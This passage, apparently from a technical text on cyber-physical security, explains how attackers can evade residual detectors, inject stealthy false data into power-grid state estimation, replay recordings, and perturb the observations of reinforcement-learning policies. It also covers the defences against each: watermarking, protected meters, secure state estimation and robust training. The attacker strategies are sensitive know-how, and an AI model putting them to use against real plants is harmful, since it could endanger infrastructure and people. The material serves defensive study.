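The detector corrects its estimate with each residual, so it gradually follows a false reading. Suppose an attacker adds 30 centimetres to every depth reading. Leaving noise aside, the residual is 30 centimetres in the first minute, then 18, 12 and 9, and it settles at 6. By then the estimate is 24 centimetres from the true depth. For the tank, the fraction of a steady bias that remains in the residual is

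(1 − A) / (1 − A + K)

which is 0.1 divided by 0.5, or one fifth.

A sudden bias still causes a large residual at the start. An attacker who introduces the bias slowly avoids this, and can build it up to almost 30 centimetres before the residual reaches the 6-centimetre threshold. If the attacker lowers the readings by that much, the pump rule raises the water by almost 20 centimetres. The detector in the earlier example, which predicted the depth from the pump commands alone (K = 0), limited the rise to 4 centimetres.

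Setting K to zero is rarely practical, though, because rain, a leak or a small model error would then make the prediction drift from the true depth with nothing to correct it. The engineer has to trade resistance to slow attacks against tolerance of an imperfect model.

The problem is worse when A is 1, as for a sealed tank whose level stays constant on its own, because a steady bias then vanishes from the residual entirely. A ship's position is much like this because nothing in the equations of motion pulls the ship back to its true latitude. A filter that follows a slowly growing offset therefore ends up estimating the false position. The test that Raymaker and colleagues used on ship reports checks for jumps of more than 5 kilometres, so slow drift could pass it.

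An adaptive attacker who controls the reading and knows the detector can choose the residual exactly. The attacker can avoid triggering the three-sigma test by holding the residual just below 3 indefinitely. To avoid triggering the cumulative sum, the attacker must keep the total of the residuals over n samples to at most 5 + 0.5n, so their long-run average cannot exceed 0.5. In the tank, these limits allow steady biases of about 30 and 5 centimetres, respectively. This tighter limit is a better reason to use a cumulative sum than its speed against attackers who are not trying to hide.

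Gupta and colleagues point out a related weakness in the chi-squared test, which engineers often sum over a window of recent samples. An attacker can hold the residual at a constant value that keeps the sum below the threshold. A test that compares the whole distribution of recent residuals with the usual one could detect that they have stopped varying. But they also describe an attack from earlier research that evades this test. With a single sensor, the attacker reverses the sign of every residual. Because the noise is symmetric, the distribution stays the same, but every correction moves the estimate the wrong way.

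Gupta and colleagues show that when the attacker cannot reach a few of the sensors, the false residuals no longer fit the genuine ones, and the joint statistics shift. If the operator also knows the form of the attack, the best test calculates the probability that an attack has begun and raises the alarm when that probability passes a threshold. Knowing the form of the attack is a demanding condition, although they also treat the case of several possible attacks.

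### False readings that fit the grid

Power-grid operators rely on residual tests every day. Their control centres collect readings from many meters and estimate the voltage angle at each bus, the variable that determines how power flows. In the usual simplified model, the readings z and the angles x satisfy

z = Hx + e

where e is meter error and H depends on the layout and electrical properties of the grid. The control centre finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, then checks whether the length of z − Hx̂ exceeds a threshold.

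Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, found that this test misses a whole family of errors. Suppose the attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any list of changes to the angles. The best-fitting estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two added terms cancel. The residual is exactly what it was before the attack, so no choice of threshold helps.

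A grid with three buses and three identical lines shows why. Suppose 10 megawatts flow from A to B, 5 from B to C, and 15 from A to C. In the simplified model, the flow on the direct line from A to C must equal the sum of the other two. If someone changes the first reading to 13, the sum becomes 18, which doesn't match the third reading of 15. If they also change the third reading to 18, the readings are consistent again. Dán and Sandberg explain in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems* that such readings correspond to a physical state the grid could be in, and the test flags only readings that don't.

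In simulations by Liu and colleagues on a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, falsifying only 10 well-chosen meters was usually enough to change one chosen angle by a chosen amount. When the attacker controlled a random 30 per cent of the meters, a hidden attack existed about 60 per cent of the time on this grid and about 10 per cent of the time on one with 118 buses. The attack also requires knowing H, which Liu and colleagues consider difficult but not safe to rule out, since commercial maps of the North American grid show its plants, substations and major lines. The cancellation is exact only in the linear model. Real power flows are nonlinear, so large false changes may leave some trace.

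*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* proves that protecting a set of basic measurements, meaning just enough of them to determine every angle, is both necessary and sufficient to restore detection. In the three-bus grid, any two meters are enough. If the attacker cannot alter the readings from A to B and from B to C, those readings determine what the third must be, so any change to it is detectable. If only one of the three meters is protected, an attack can still go undetected.

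The number of protected meters must equal the number of unknown angles, which is one less than the number of buses because one bus serves as the reference. The 300-bus grid needs 299 protected meters, over a quarter of the total. Dán and Sandberg also consider an operator who can protect fewer. Their method repeatedly finds the hidden attacks that alter the fewest meters and protects the meters that appear in most of them, so that the easiest remaining attack becomes harder.

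Protecting whole substations is more economical, because one device can secure every reading a substation sends. For complete protection, every unprotected substation must have a protected neighbour, although this may not be enough. Protected readings also help statistical tests that do not aim at complete protection. *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2023) found in simulations that using the locations of secured sensors raised the probability of detection by up to 30 per cent at the same false-alarm rate.

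### Random changes to the commands

Replay, which Dibaji and colleagues describe in the Stuxnet attack, defeats residual tests in a different way, because recordings of normal operation satisfy the plant's equations. In the tank, the gap between the detector's current estimate and its estimate at the time of the recording halves every minute, so the residuals soon match those from the recording, which were normal.

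In *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009), Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a way to detect replayed readings. The controller adds a small random number to each command and gives the same number to the detector. Replayed readings reflect the numbers added when they were recorded rather than the current ones, so they disagree with the detector's prediction. Engineers call the added signal a watermark. In *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) class this method as active detection because the defender deliberately disturbs the plant instead of only observing it.

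If the random change to the pump has a standard deviation of 10 per cent of full power, a replay raises the standard deviation of the residual from 2 centimetres to 3.8. The share of readings beyond the 6-centimetre threshold rises from 0.27 per cent to about 12 per cent, so an alarm follows within minutes.

The watermark makes the plant less steady even when nobody is attacking. It adds fluctuations with a standard deviation of 2.8 centimetres to the true depth, and the pump changes speed every minute. Halving the watermark halves those fluctuations, but only 2 per cent of replayed readings then exceed the threshold. For a linear controller, the engineer can calculate the added fluctuations in advance. A neural-network policy may react unevenly to the extra movement, so the engineer has to measure them, preferably after training the policy with the watermark switched on.

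A watermark reveals only readings that fail to respond to it. If an attacker subtracts 30 centimetres from each live reading, the readings still contain the response, so the watermark adds nothing to the ordinary residual test. It also doesn't help with sensors that the commands do not affect, such as an outdoor thermometer, or while the pump is stuck at its limit. Most seriously, an attacker who reads the commands and has an exact model can calculate and forge the response, as in the earlier simulation of two automated vehicles.

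Li and colleagues propose checking the commands as well as the sensor readings. Their input residual is the difference between the actual command and the command the control law would give for the estimated state. They report that a detector using this residual finds attacks more reliably than one using only the output residual, because attacks and ordinary faults affect the two residuals differently. The theory covers linear plants and controllers, so it does not directly apply to a neural-network policy.

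### Detectors trained on data

Where no good model of the plant exists, engineers can train a detector on recordings of normal operation. *A Survey of Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abshari and Sridhar, 2025) groups the published methods into machine learning, deep learning, mathematical models, invariants and hybrids. An invariant is a rule the plant must always obey, for example that the tank cannot fill faster than the pump can deliver water. One common learned design is still a residual test, but with a trained neural network in place of A, B and C. The network predicts the next reading from recent readings and commands, and the detector raises an alarm when the prediction error is too large.

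A learned detector makes different errors from a model-based test. A model-based test gives false alarms when its equations or noise levels are wrong, for instance because the pump has worn out. A learned detector also gives them when the plant enters a legitimate condition that was not in the recordings, such as the first heatwave or an unusual maintenance schedule. Replacing or retraining the controller can have the same effect, because the new policy may produce command sequences that were not in the recordings, even though the same equations still describe the tank. Anyone who updates a learned controller may therefore have to retrain the learned detector too, which requires clean recordings.

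Linear models and neural networks also miss different attacks. For a linear model, the engineer can calculate which errors would go undetected, as Liu and colleagues did for the grid, and use the result to choose which meters to protect. The attacks a neural network would miss are hard to list. It may happen to predict some abnormal sequences accurately, and an attacker with a copy of the network can search for them. But a learned detector may flag readings that are physically possible but unusual. For example, a false set of grid readings can satisfy every equation and still describe a pattern of demand that never occurs at three in the morning. An attacker who knows the usual patterns can avoid this by choosing false readings that fit them.

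The chi-squared test also differs from a learned detector in how its threshold is set. Its threshold comes from a formula, which is only as accurate as its assumptions about noise. A learned detector's threshold usually comes from data, and estimating a low false-alarm rate takes a long recording. For a rate of one false alarm in 10,000 readings, the tank's operator would need 100,000 clean readings to expect ten false alarms, or about ten weeks of data at one reading a minute. If an attacker was already active during those weeks, the detector learns to treat the attack as normal.

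Abshari and Sridhar consider hybrid systems, which combine learned detection with known attack signatures, particularly effective against both familiar and new threats. This is plausible where the parts fail in different circumstances. A check based on the plant's equations will not raise an alarm merely because the policy has changed, and a learned detector may flag a state that the equations allow. But the combined system produces the false alarms of both parts unless the engineer raises the thresholds, and neither part can detect a covert attacker who keeps the readings both physically consistent and ordinary.

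## Estimating the true state from partly false measurements

After a detector raises an alarm, the controller still needs an estimate of the state to choose its next command. Secure state estimation is the problem of working out the state when up to q sensors may report any value and nobody knows which ones. Solving it takes more sensors than the controller would need if they all worked.

### Five thermometers

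Suppose five thermometers in one room read 19.9, 20.0, 20.1, 35 and 35 degrees. The first three are correct to within a tenth of a degree, and an attacker has falsified the other two. The average is 26 degrees, about 6 degrees too high, but the median, or middle reading, is 20.1. The attacker would need to falsify a third reading to push the median above every true one. Changing the 20.1 to 35, for example, would raise the median to 35, and with three false readings the attacker could set it to any value.

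The general counts are easiest to see if the true thermometers agree exactly. If at most q of 2q + 1 thermometers are false, at least q + 1 give the correct reading. At most q can agree on a wrong one, so any reading that q + 1 thermometers share is correct. With only 2q thermometers, half could read 20 and half 35, and there would be no way to tell which half is false.

If an attacker can control up to q thermometers, q + 1 are enough to notice that something is wrong, because at least one is true. The false ones either disagree with it or report the right temperature. With only q thermometers, the attacker could control all of them and make them agree on a false temperature. Five thermometers are enough to correct two false readings, or to notice an attack on as many as four.

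### Sensors that measure different things

The sensors in most plants measure different quantities, so a simple vote is not possible. For example, a vehicle on a straight track, whose state is its position and speed, might have three position sensors and two speedometers. One position sensor is enough to determine the state, because two successive positions give the speed. The speedometers alone are not enough, because a vehicle moving at 10 metres a second could be anywhere on the track. Engineers call a plant observable from a set of sensors if the sensors' readings over time, together with the known commands, determine the plant's state.

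Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved that an estimator can recover the state of a linear plant despite q false sensors exactly when the plant stays observable after losing any 2q sensors, a property called 2q-sparse observability. In the vehicle, removing any two sensors leaves at least one position sensor, so the estimator can correct one false sensor. To correct two, the vehicle would have to stay observable after losing any four sensors, but it is unobservable without its three position sensors. With five position sensors, the estimator could have corrected two false sensors.

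Fawzi and colleagues write the condition as

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q for every z ≠ 0

where the exponent T − 1 comes from observing the plant for T steps. Here z is the difference between two possible states. The left side counts the sensors whose readings would differ between those states at some point during the T steps. Two vehicles 100 metres apart and moving at the same speed give different readings on only three of the five sensors, so 2q must be less than three. Waiting longer helps only up to a point. Once T reaches the number of variables in the state, which is two for the vehicle, further readings never raise the number of false sensors an estimator can correct.

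Fawzi and colleagues also proved that, for almost every choice of numbers for A and C, the state can be recovered whenever fewer than half the sensors are false, which is the best possible limit. But real plants have zeros in their matrices for physical reasons (a speedometer's reading does not depend on position, for example), and those zeros can reduce how many false sensors the plant can tolerate.

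Feedback can sometimes raise the number of false sensors that can be corrected again. Suppose the vehicle's onboard controller is wired to its sensors and only a remote centre relies on radio, as with the drone described earlier. If the onboard controller steers the vehicle towards a fixed point, the speed starts to depend on the position, and the centre can work out the position from a speedometer alone. The centre can then use all five sensors to estimate the position, and can correct two false ones. Fawzi and colleagues show that a suitable choice of feedback achieves this maximum in any linear plant that the actuator can fully steer, with little restriction on how fast the plant settles.

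### Why the factor is two

When q sensors are false and the operator doesn't know which ones, the plant must do more than stay observable after any q sensors are removed. That condition is enough only if the operator knows which sensors to ignore. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) explains the extra requirement by comparison with error-correcting codes, which add redundant symbols to a message so that a receiver can repair damage.

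In one example, a plant has five sensors, and two of its possible states give the same reading on the first sensor but different readings on the other four. The attacker controls two sensors. Sensors 2 and 3 give readings that fit the first state, and sensors 4 and 5 give readings that fit the second. Either the plant is in the first state and sensors 4 and 5 are false, or it is in the second and sensors 2 and 3 are false. Each explanation requires two false sensors, so the operator cannot tell which is correct.

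The same attack works whenever two states differ on 2q sensors or fewer, because the attacker can split those sensors into two groups of at most q each. If the states differ on more than 2q sensors, no set of readings is within q changes of both.

Detecting that some of q sensors are false only requires the plant to stay observable after any q sensors are removed. The vehicle meets this condition for two false sensors, but an estimator can still get the state wrong. If an attacker shifts two position sensors by the same 100 metres, their readings disagree with the third, so the operator knows that something is false. An estimator that assumes the fewest false sensors then rejects the third, which is the only true position sensor. If the attacker shifts all three by the same distance, their readings agree.

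Training a better policy does not remove this limit. Fawzi and colleagues proved that if a control rule based on past readings brings a linear plant to its target fast enough despite q false sensors, then the state can be recovered from those readings. A neural network is one such rule. The speed condition is needed because some plants settle without any sensors. The tank, for example, drifts back to one metre if its pump stays at half power. The result also means an engineer loses no resilience by building a secure estimator first and feeding its output to an ordinary controller.

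Mishra and colleagues point out that the coding argument also holds for nonlinear plants without noise. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) uses a nonlinear version of sparse observability, a condition an engineer can check before the plant runs.

If too many sensors are false to determine the true state uniquely, the readings may still narrow the possibilities. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) gives a weaker condition under which the true state is on a finite list of candidates. A controller could then look for a command that is safe for all of them. For example, if the vehicle is either 50 or 150 metres from an obstacle, it can brake as if the distance were 50.

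### Finding the false sensors

The most direct method is to try every group of p − q sensors, out of p in total, and look for a state that fits all the group's readings. At least p − 2q sensors in each group give true readings, and under the 2q condition those readings alone determine the state. Any state that fits the whole group must therefore be the true one.

Mishra and colleagues tried this on a simulated plant with five sensors, two of them false. They ran a Kalman filter for each of the ten groups of three, and only the group with no false sensors passed the residual test. But the number of groups grows quickly with the number of sensors. If a third of the sensors may be false, there are 3,003 groups for 15 sensors and about 30 million for 30.

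*On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case without the computing time growing explosively with the size of the problem. Even checking whether a plant is sparse observable is hard in this sense. But the plants in the proof have a state that never changes, so later readings add no information to the first ones.

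Recovering the state is easier for many moving plants. The motion of a linear plant is a sum of patterns that grow or fade at their own rates. If at least 2q + 1 sensors can observe the patterns belonging to each rate, Mao and colleagues can recover the state in polynomial time. They split the problem into one small problem per rate and recover each part of the state separately, through what is effectively a vote among the sensors. If no two independent patterns share a rate, this method works whenever recovery is possible. An engineer should check for this case first because the check is quick.

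#### Convex relaxation

Fawzi and colleagues speed up the general case by changing what the estimator minimises. The exact method looks for the state that contradicts the fewest sensors. The relaxed method adds up the sizes of the contradictions:

minimise Σᵢ ‖Yᵢ − Oᵢx‖

Here Yᵢ contains sensor i's readings over the time window, and Oᵢx contains the readings it would have given if the plant had started in state x. The problem is convex, so a computer can improve a guess step by step without getting stuck at a wrong answer. With five thermometers, the temperature with the smallest sum is the median reading.

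The relaxed method can fail where the exact one succeeds. Suppose three thermometers are in a room at 20 degrees, but one reports in tenths of a degree. Its reading should be 200, but an attacker changes it to 350. An estimate of 20 degrees disagrees with only that thermometer, but by 150 units. An estimate of 35 degrees disagrees with the other two by 15 units each, a total of 30, so the relaxed method returns 35 degrees. Rescaling the readings solves the problem here. In a larger plant, a sensor may respond strongly to one part of the state and weakly to another, so no single rescaling is certain to work.

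Fawzi and colleagues simulated one randomly generated plant with 20 sensors, and the relaxed method recovered the state every time with up to five false sensors. The exact method could handle nine in almost any plant with 20 sensors. Fawzi and colleagues also chose the false sensors and their errors at random, but an adaptive attacker would look for the combinations that make the method fail.

#### Satisfiability-based search

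*Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014) keeps the exact problem but tries to avoid checking most of the groups of sensors. One program selects at most q sensors to treat as false, and a second looks for a state that fits the readings from all the others. If there is no such state, the second program finds a small set of sensors whose readings cannot all be true, and the first never again makes a selection that treats that whole set as correct.

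In the thermometer example, the first proposal might be that all five readings are true. No single temperature fits them all, and the second program finds that a reading of 19.9 is incompatible with a reading of 35. Every later proposal must treat at least one of those two readings as false, which rules out many combinations at once. After a few such conflicts, the only remaining proposal is that both readings of 35 are false.

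Shoukry and colleagues found that using small conflicts, instead of ruling out one proposal at a time, cut the number of rounds by a factor of about 50 on average. But the worst case is no better. For 15 sensors with up to five false, their formulas give a maximum of 5,005 rounds with small conflicts and 4,944 without. Mishra and colleagues later adapted the method to random noise and measured a tenfold saving over the full search with 15 sensors. They ran the Kalman filters for every group before either search began, so the saving applies only to the search.

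Shoukry and colleagues also report that the relaxed method gave wrong answers in several of their tests. But half the sensors were false in those tests, which is too many for any method to guarantee the right answer. The thermometer with the different scale shows the weakness more clearly, because the exact method is certain to succeed in that case.

### What noise does to the guarantee

Without noise, a true sensor fits the true state exactly, so any mismatch proves that a reading is false. Noise makes even true sensors disagree slightly, so an attacker can hide small errors among the ordinary ones. With the five thermometers, two false readings can move the median only within the range from 19.9 to 20.1.

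Shoukry and colleagues prove a similar result for linear plants whose noise has a known maximum size. An attack that passes the test can shift the estimate by at most a multiple of that maximum. The multiple grows when the sensors under attack carry most of the information about some part of the state. Sparse observability is a yes-or-no property, so it does not show how large the multiple is. For example, the vehicle counts as observable from one position sensor, but if that sensor is accurate to one metre and reports once a second, a speed calculated from two successive positions can be wrong by two metres a second.

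When the noise is random, Mishra and colleagues compare the average size of the residuals over a long window with the size that noise alone would produce. With high probability, the resulting estimate is almost as accurate as one from the least informative group of p − q true sensors. No method can guarantee more, because the attacker might choose the q most useful sensors and make them report only zeros. This guarantee requires a long enough window, and a fast plant may reach a dangerous state before the window ends. It also requires the operator to know the plant's equations and the strength of the noise, which operators of plants with learned controllers often don't know.

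### When commands are false too

So far the estimator has known which commands the plant received. If an attacker alters them, the estimator has to recover the state without relying on every command. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter property called strong observability, meaning that the readings determine the state even if the commands are unknown. The paper proves that recovery from r false commands and s false sensors is possible exactly when the plant stays strongly observable with any 2r commands unknown and any 2s sensors removed. The factor of two arises for the same reason as before.

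A tank with three level sensors meets this condition for one false sensor and a false pump command, because each sensor measures the depth directly. In some plants, including this tank, the estimator can recover the state even if every command is false, so there is no general rule that more than half the actuators must receive unaltered commands.

The search is larger because it covers both sensors and actuators. For 24 sensors and 10 actuators, with a fifth of each under attack, Showkatbakhsh and colleagues count about 480,000 combinations. Their satisfiability-based method needed far fewer. They also simulated a simplified chemical plant with 10 sensors and 4 actuators, where the attacker controlled two sensors and one actuator. The method recovered the state in about 0.2 seconds of computing, after eight samples taken five seconds apart.

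The recovered state was from the first sample, so it was already 35 seconds old. The plant's equations were also valid only near its normal operating point, and a successful attack could move the plant away from that point. Knowing the state does not restore control, either. Fawzi and colleagues note that when actuators are under attack, in general no control rule can stabilise the plant.

### Sensors that fail together

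All these results assume a limit on the number of false sensors, and they hold only if that assumption is true. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) repeats the usual argument that an attacker needs considerable time to take over a sensor. This is reasonable if the attacker has to break into each device separately, but it fails for spoofed satellite signals, which can mislead many receivers at once, as they did with the ships in the eastern Mediterranean. If the vehicle's three position sensors are all satellite receivers, one transmitter can falsify all three, and their readings will agree.

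It is safer to count sensors that one attack can falsify as a single sensor. The model of Mao and colleagues allows this, because a sensor in it may report several numbers at once. Counted this way, the vehicle has only one source of position, so it cannot correct a false position. Comparing the position with the speedometer readings would reveal a sudden jump of 100 metres, but not a drift slow enough to fall within the speedometers' normal error. Two independent sources of position are enough to detect a disagreement, but correcting one false source takes three, such as a satellite receiver, a camera that recognises landmarks and a reader for markers on the track.

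Learned perception can make the errors of separate sensors dependent again. Suppose three cameras watch the gauge on the tank, and three neural networks trained on the same pictures read the depth from them. If each network is wrong on one picture in a hundred, and the errors are independent, two or more are wrong together about three times in 10,000. If half of each network's errors come from conditions missing from the shared training data, such as unusual glare, and all three fail together in those conditions, the rate rises to about 50 in 10,000. An attacker can raise it further by finding a change to the gauge that misleads all three. Separate training data would help with the missing conditions, but a float or pressure sensor would also remove the dependence on what the cameras can see.

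Fawzi and colleagues tested the relaxed method on a simulated 14-bus power network with three kinds of sensor. Fourteen sensors measured the power entering or leaving each bus, 20 measured the flow along each line, and one measured the angle of a generator's rotor. Both kinds of power reading depend on the same angles, so each kind can be checked against the other. With up to four false sensors, the method recovered the state in all 200 simulations run for each number. With up to 12, it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

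The researchers did not allow attacks on the rotor sensor. Power flows depend only on differences between angles, so shifting every angle by the same amount changes none of the other 34 readings. If an attacker could reach the rotor sensor, the network would fail the 2q condition even for a single false sensor. The researchers also chose the false sensors at random in their simulations, whereas an intruder who takes over a substation could falsify all of its readings together.

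## Training a policy to tolerate false observations and altered actions

Detectors and secure estimators limit how wrong an unnoticed reading can be, but some error still reaches the policy. In the tank, the cumulative-sum test lets through a steady bias of about 5 centimetres. A neural network may react strongly even to an error of that size. Engineers can train it to react less, either by penalising large reactions to small changes in the observations or by having an attacker falsify the observations during training.

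Unlike in secure state estimation, the attacker in this research can usually change every number the policy receives, but each only slightly.

### Acting on a false state

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) added an attacker to this model in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. When the plant is in state s, the attacker shows the policy a state ν(s) chosen from a permitted set B(s). For the tank, B(s) could contain every depth within 5 centimetres of the true one. The policy chooses an action based on ν(s), but the action's effect depends on the true state s. They call this a state-adversarial Markov decision process.

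For a policy that no longer changes, an engineer can compute the worst case. The attacker faces an ordinary decision process, in which choosing an action means choosing what to show, and the attacker's reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. The policy's value V(s), its expected return from state s under the most damaging attack, satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

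Here π(a|ŝ) is the probability that the policy picks action a when given the false state ŝ, and p(s′|s,a) is the probability that the plant then moves from s to s′. The false state appears only in the policy's term. The engineer starts with any guess for V, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so the guesses converge on the true values. The exact calculation requires listing every state and knowing the probabilities, so it works only for small problems.

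Finding the best policy is harder because the attacker's best choice changes whenever the policy does. Zhang and colleagues use an example with three states and two actions to show what can go wrong.

### Three states and a coin toss

The three states form a ring, and in each one the policy can stay or move on to the next. Moving on from state 1 earns one point, and so does staying in state 2 or state 3. Everything else earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, a point at every step adds up to 100. Without an attacker, the best policy moves on from state 1 and stays in state 2 or state 3, which earns 100 from any starting state.

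Now suppose the attacker can show any state as any other. When the plant is in state 1, the attacker shows state 2, so the policy stays and earns nothing. When the plant is in state 2 or 3, the attacker shows state 1, so the policy moves on and again earns nothing. The values under the worst attack are:

| Policy | Starting in state 1 | Starting in state 2 | Starting in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
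| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin in every state | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The coin toss ignores the observation, so the attacker cannot influence it. Eight policies are deterministic, meaning they always take the same action for the same observed state. Six of them use both actions, and the attacker can reduce each of these to zero. The other two are in the table, and each does worse than the coin toss from at least one starting state. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as a random one from every starting state.

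The example also has no optimal policy, meaning one that does at least as well as every other policy from every state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, because always staying does. If it ever moved on after seeing state 1, the attacker could make it lose points by showing it state 1 while the plant was in state 2. So it would have to stay whatever it saw, but then it would earn nothing from state 1, where the coin toss earns 50.

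This definition of optimal is demanding. If each starting state is equally likely, always staying earns about 67 on average, more than the coin toss. A designer who knows where the plant starts can rank policies by a single number. But the designer must choose which starting states matter most, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't require.

### A bound on the lost value

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much value an attacker can take away:

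max over s of [V₀(s) − V(s)] ≤ α × max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

V₀(s) is the policy's value without an attacker. D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. It is 0 if the false observation leaves the action probabilities unchanged and 1 if the two distributions have no action in common. The constant is

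α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest reward in absolute value)

The squared term appears because a wrong action reduces the immediate reward and also moves the plant to a different state, which affects every later step.

With γ at 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, returns lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200. The bound improves on that limit only when D is below about 1 per cent. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the limit is 100, and D has to be below about half a per cent.

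A small change to the coin-toss example shows how loose the bound is. Suppose the policy takes the rewarded action with probability 0.51 in every state. The attacker can reduce that to 0.49, which lowers the value from 51 to 49. The loss is only 2, but D is 0.02 and the bound allows a loss of 396. The bound is even less useful for the hand-written pump rule. If the rule adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of full power, a reading 5 centimetres off gives a D of about 20 per cent, yet the water moves by only about 3 centimetres. The theorem therefore gives a reason to keep the action distribution steady, but it isn't useful for estimating the damage.

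### Penalising large reactions

The training penalty follows from the bound. For a policy that outputs an average action μ(s) and adds noise with standard deviation σ, the penalty for one state and one action is

max over ŝ in B(s) of [μ(ŝ) − μ(s)]² / 2σ²

Training minimises the usual loss plus κ times the sum of these penalties over the states the policy visits. In the tank, the pump rule changes the setting by 5 per cent of full power for a 5-centimetre error, so with σ at 10 per cent its penalty is 0.125. A network that changed the setting by 50 per cent of full power for the same error would have a penalty of 12.5. If a policy picks from a short list of actions, Zhang and colleagues instead penalise it when a permitted false observation makes another action score higher than the original choice.

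The maximum inside the penalty is hard to compute for a neural network. One option is to search for the most disruptive observation, though the search may miss it. The other is to calculate an upper limit on how far the output can move, which can also certify individual actions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated robots that earn reward mainly by moving forward. A humanoid trained without the penalty earned an average return of 5,271 when nobody attacked it and 884 under the strongest attack they tried, which could change each number in the observation by up to 0.075 in normalised units. With the penalty, it earned 6,624 and 6,074, so it also did better without an attack. In the video game Pong, changing each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255 lowered an ordinary policy's score from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest, while the penalised policy still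 scored 21.

An earlier approach, which falsified observations during training and otherwise trained as usual, did much worse in these tests. When undisturbed, a one-legged robot called Hopper scored 3,168 after ordinary training but only 174 after training with half the steps under attack, so the policy had failed to learn even the basic task.

The penalty makes the policy react less to real changes as well as false ones. At the extreme, the tank's pump would run at half power regardless of the sensor reading. False readings would then have no effect, but the pump would also fail to respond to a leak.

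Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, use a network in which no output can change by more than the largest change in any input. They first train an ordinary network, then train the limited one to copy its choices while keeping a wide gap between the scores of the best and second-best actions. The method applies only to policies that choose from a list of actions.

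### Training against a learned attacker

A policy can be vulnerable even if it contains no neural network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, using a robot that moved on a grid and looked up each action in a table. The robot normally reached its goal easily, but an attacker who could shift its observed position by one square made it walk into a trap repeatedly.

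Smoothing the policy does not address this kind of weakness. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of crossing a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one may be better in fog. Training a policy only to react smoothly does not teach it to take the longer route. It has to be trained with false observations, so that it learns how they affect the whole journey.

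The 2021 method provides that experience by training a second network as the attacker. The attacker and the policy take turns improving while the other stays fixed. The researchers also gave the policy a memory of earlier observations, because a sequence can reveal a false reading that a single observation would not. On the grid, a controller with eight memory states almost cancelled the attack's effect.

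They tested the method on four simulated robots. The table gives the average return without attacks, followed by the lowest average return under any of six types of attack. For each entry, they trained 21 policies and reported the one with median robustness.

| Robot | Budget | Ordinary training | 2020 penalty | Learned attacker, memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.075 | 3,167 → 636 | 3,705 → 1,076 | 3,291 → 1,772 |
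| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.05 | 4,472 → 1,086 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 3,842 → 3,239 |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.15 | 5,687 → −872 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 5,359 → 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 0.15 | 7,117 → −660 | 3,632 → 3,028 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

The returns are negative because the learned attacker made the ordinary Ant and HalfCheetah policies run backwards. The strongest attack from 2020 had only brought them almost to a halt. The learned attacker also did more damage to the penalised policies. For example, the penalised Walker2d policy earned 3,808 under the 2020 attack but 2,908 under the learned one.

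The combination in the last column did best under attack on every robot, but which part helped most depended on the robot. On Ant, memory without a training attacker scored −513, memory with a learned attacker but no penalty scored 716, and the penalty alone scored 2,511. On Hopper and Walker2d, memory with a learned attacker beat the penalty alone. Ant's observation has 111 numbers, compared with 11 for Hopper and 17 for Walker2d, so an attacker can combine many more small changes, and smoothness seems to matter more there.

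### How the defences fared in later tests

Training an attacker alongside the policy roughly doubles the number of simulated steps. A 2022 method called WocaR avoids this by estimating the policy's worst-case return directly. Nakanishi and colleagues tested two versions of a method called VALT, which also needs no separately trained attacker. They proved that, for a fixed policy, the attacker's value function is the negative of the policy's worst-case value function, so one estimate gives both.

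They also attacked the earlier defences again, using stronger attackers trained with two learning methods, PPO and SAC. The table gives each policy's lowest average return under any attack, with the same budgets as before.

| Robot | 2020 penalty, trained with PPO | 2020 penalty, trained with SAC | Learned attacker (2021) | WocaR (2022) | VALT (2025), both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,528 | 2,947 | 1,806 | 1,575 | 3,212 and 2,986 |
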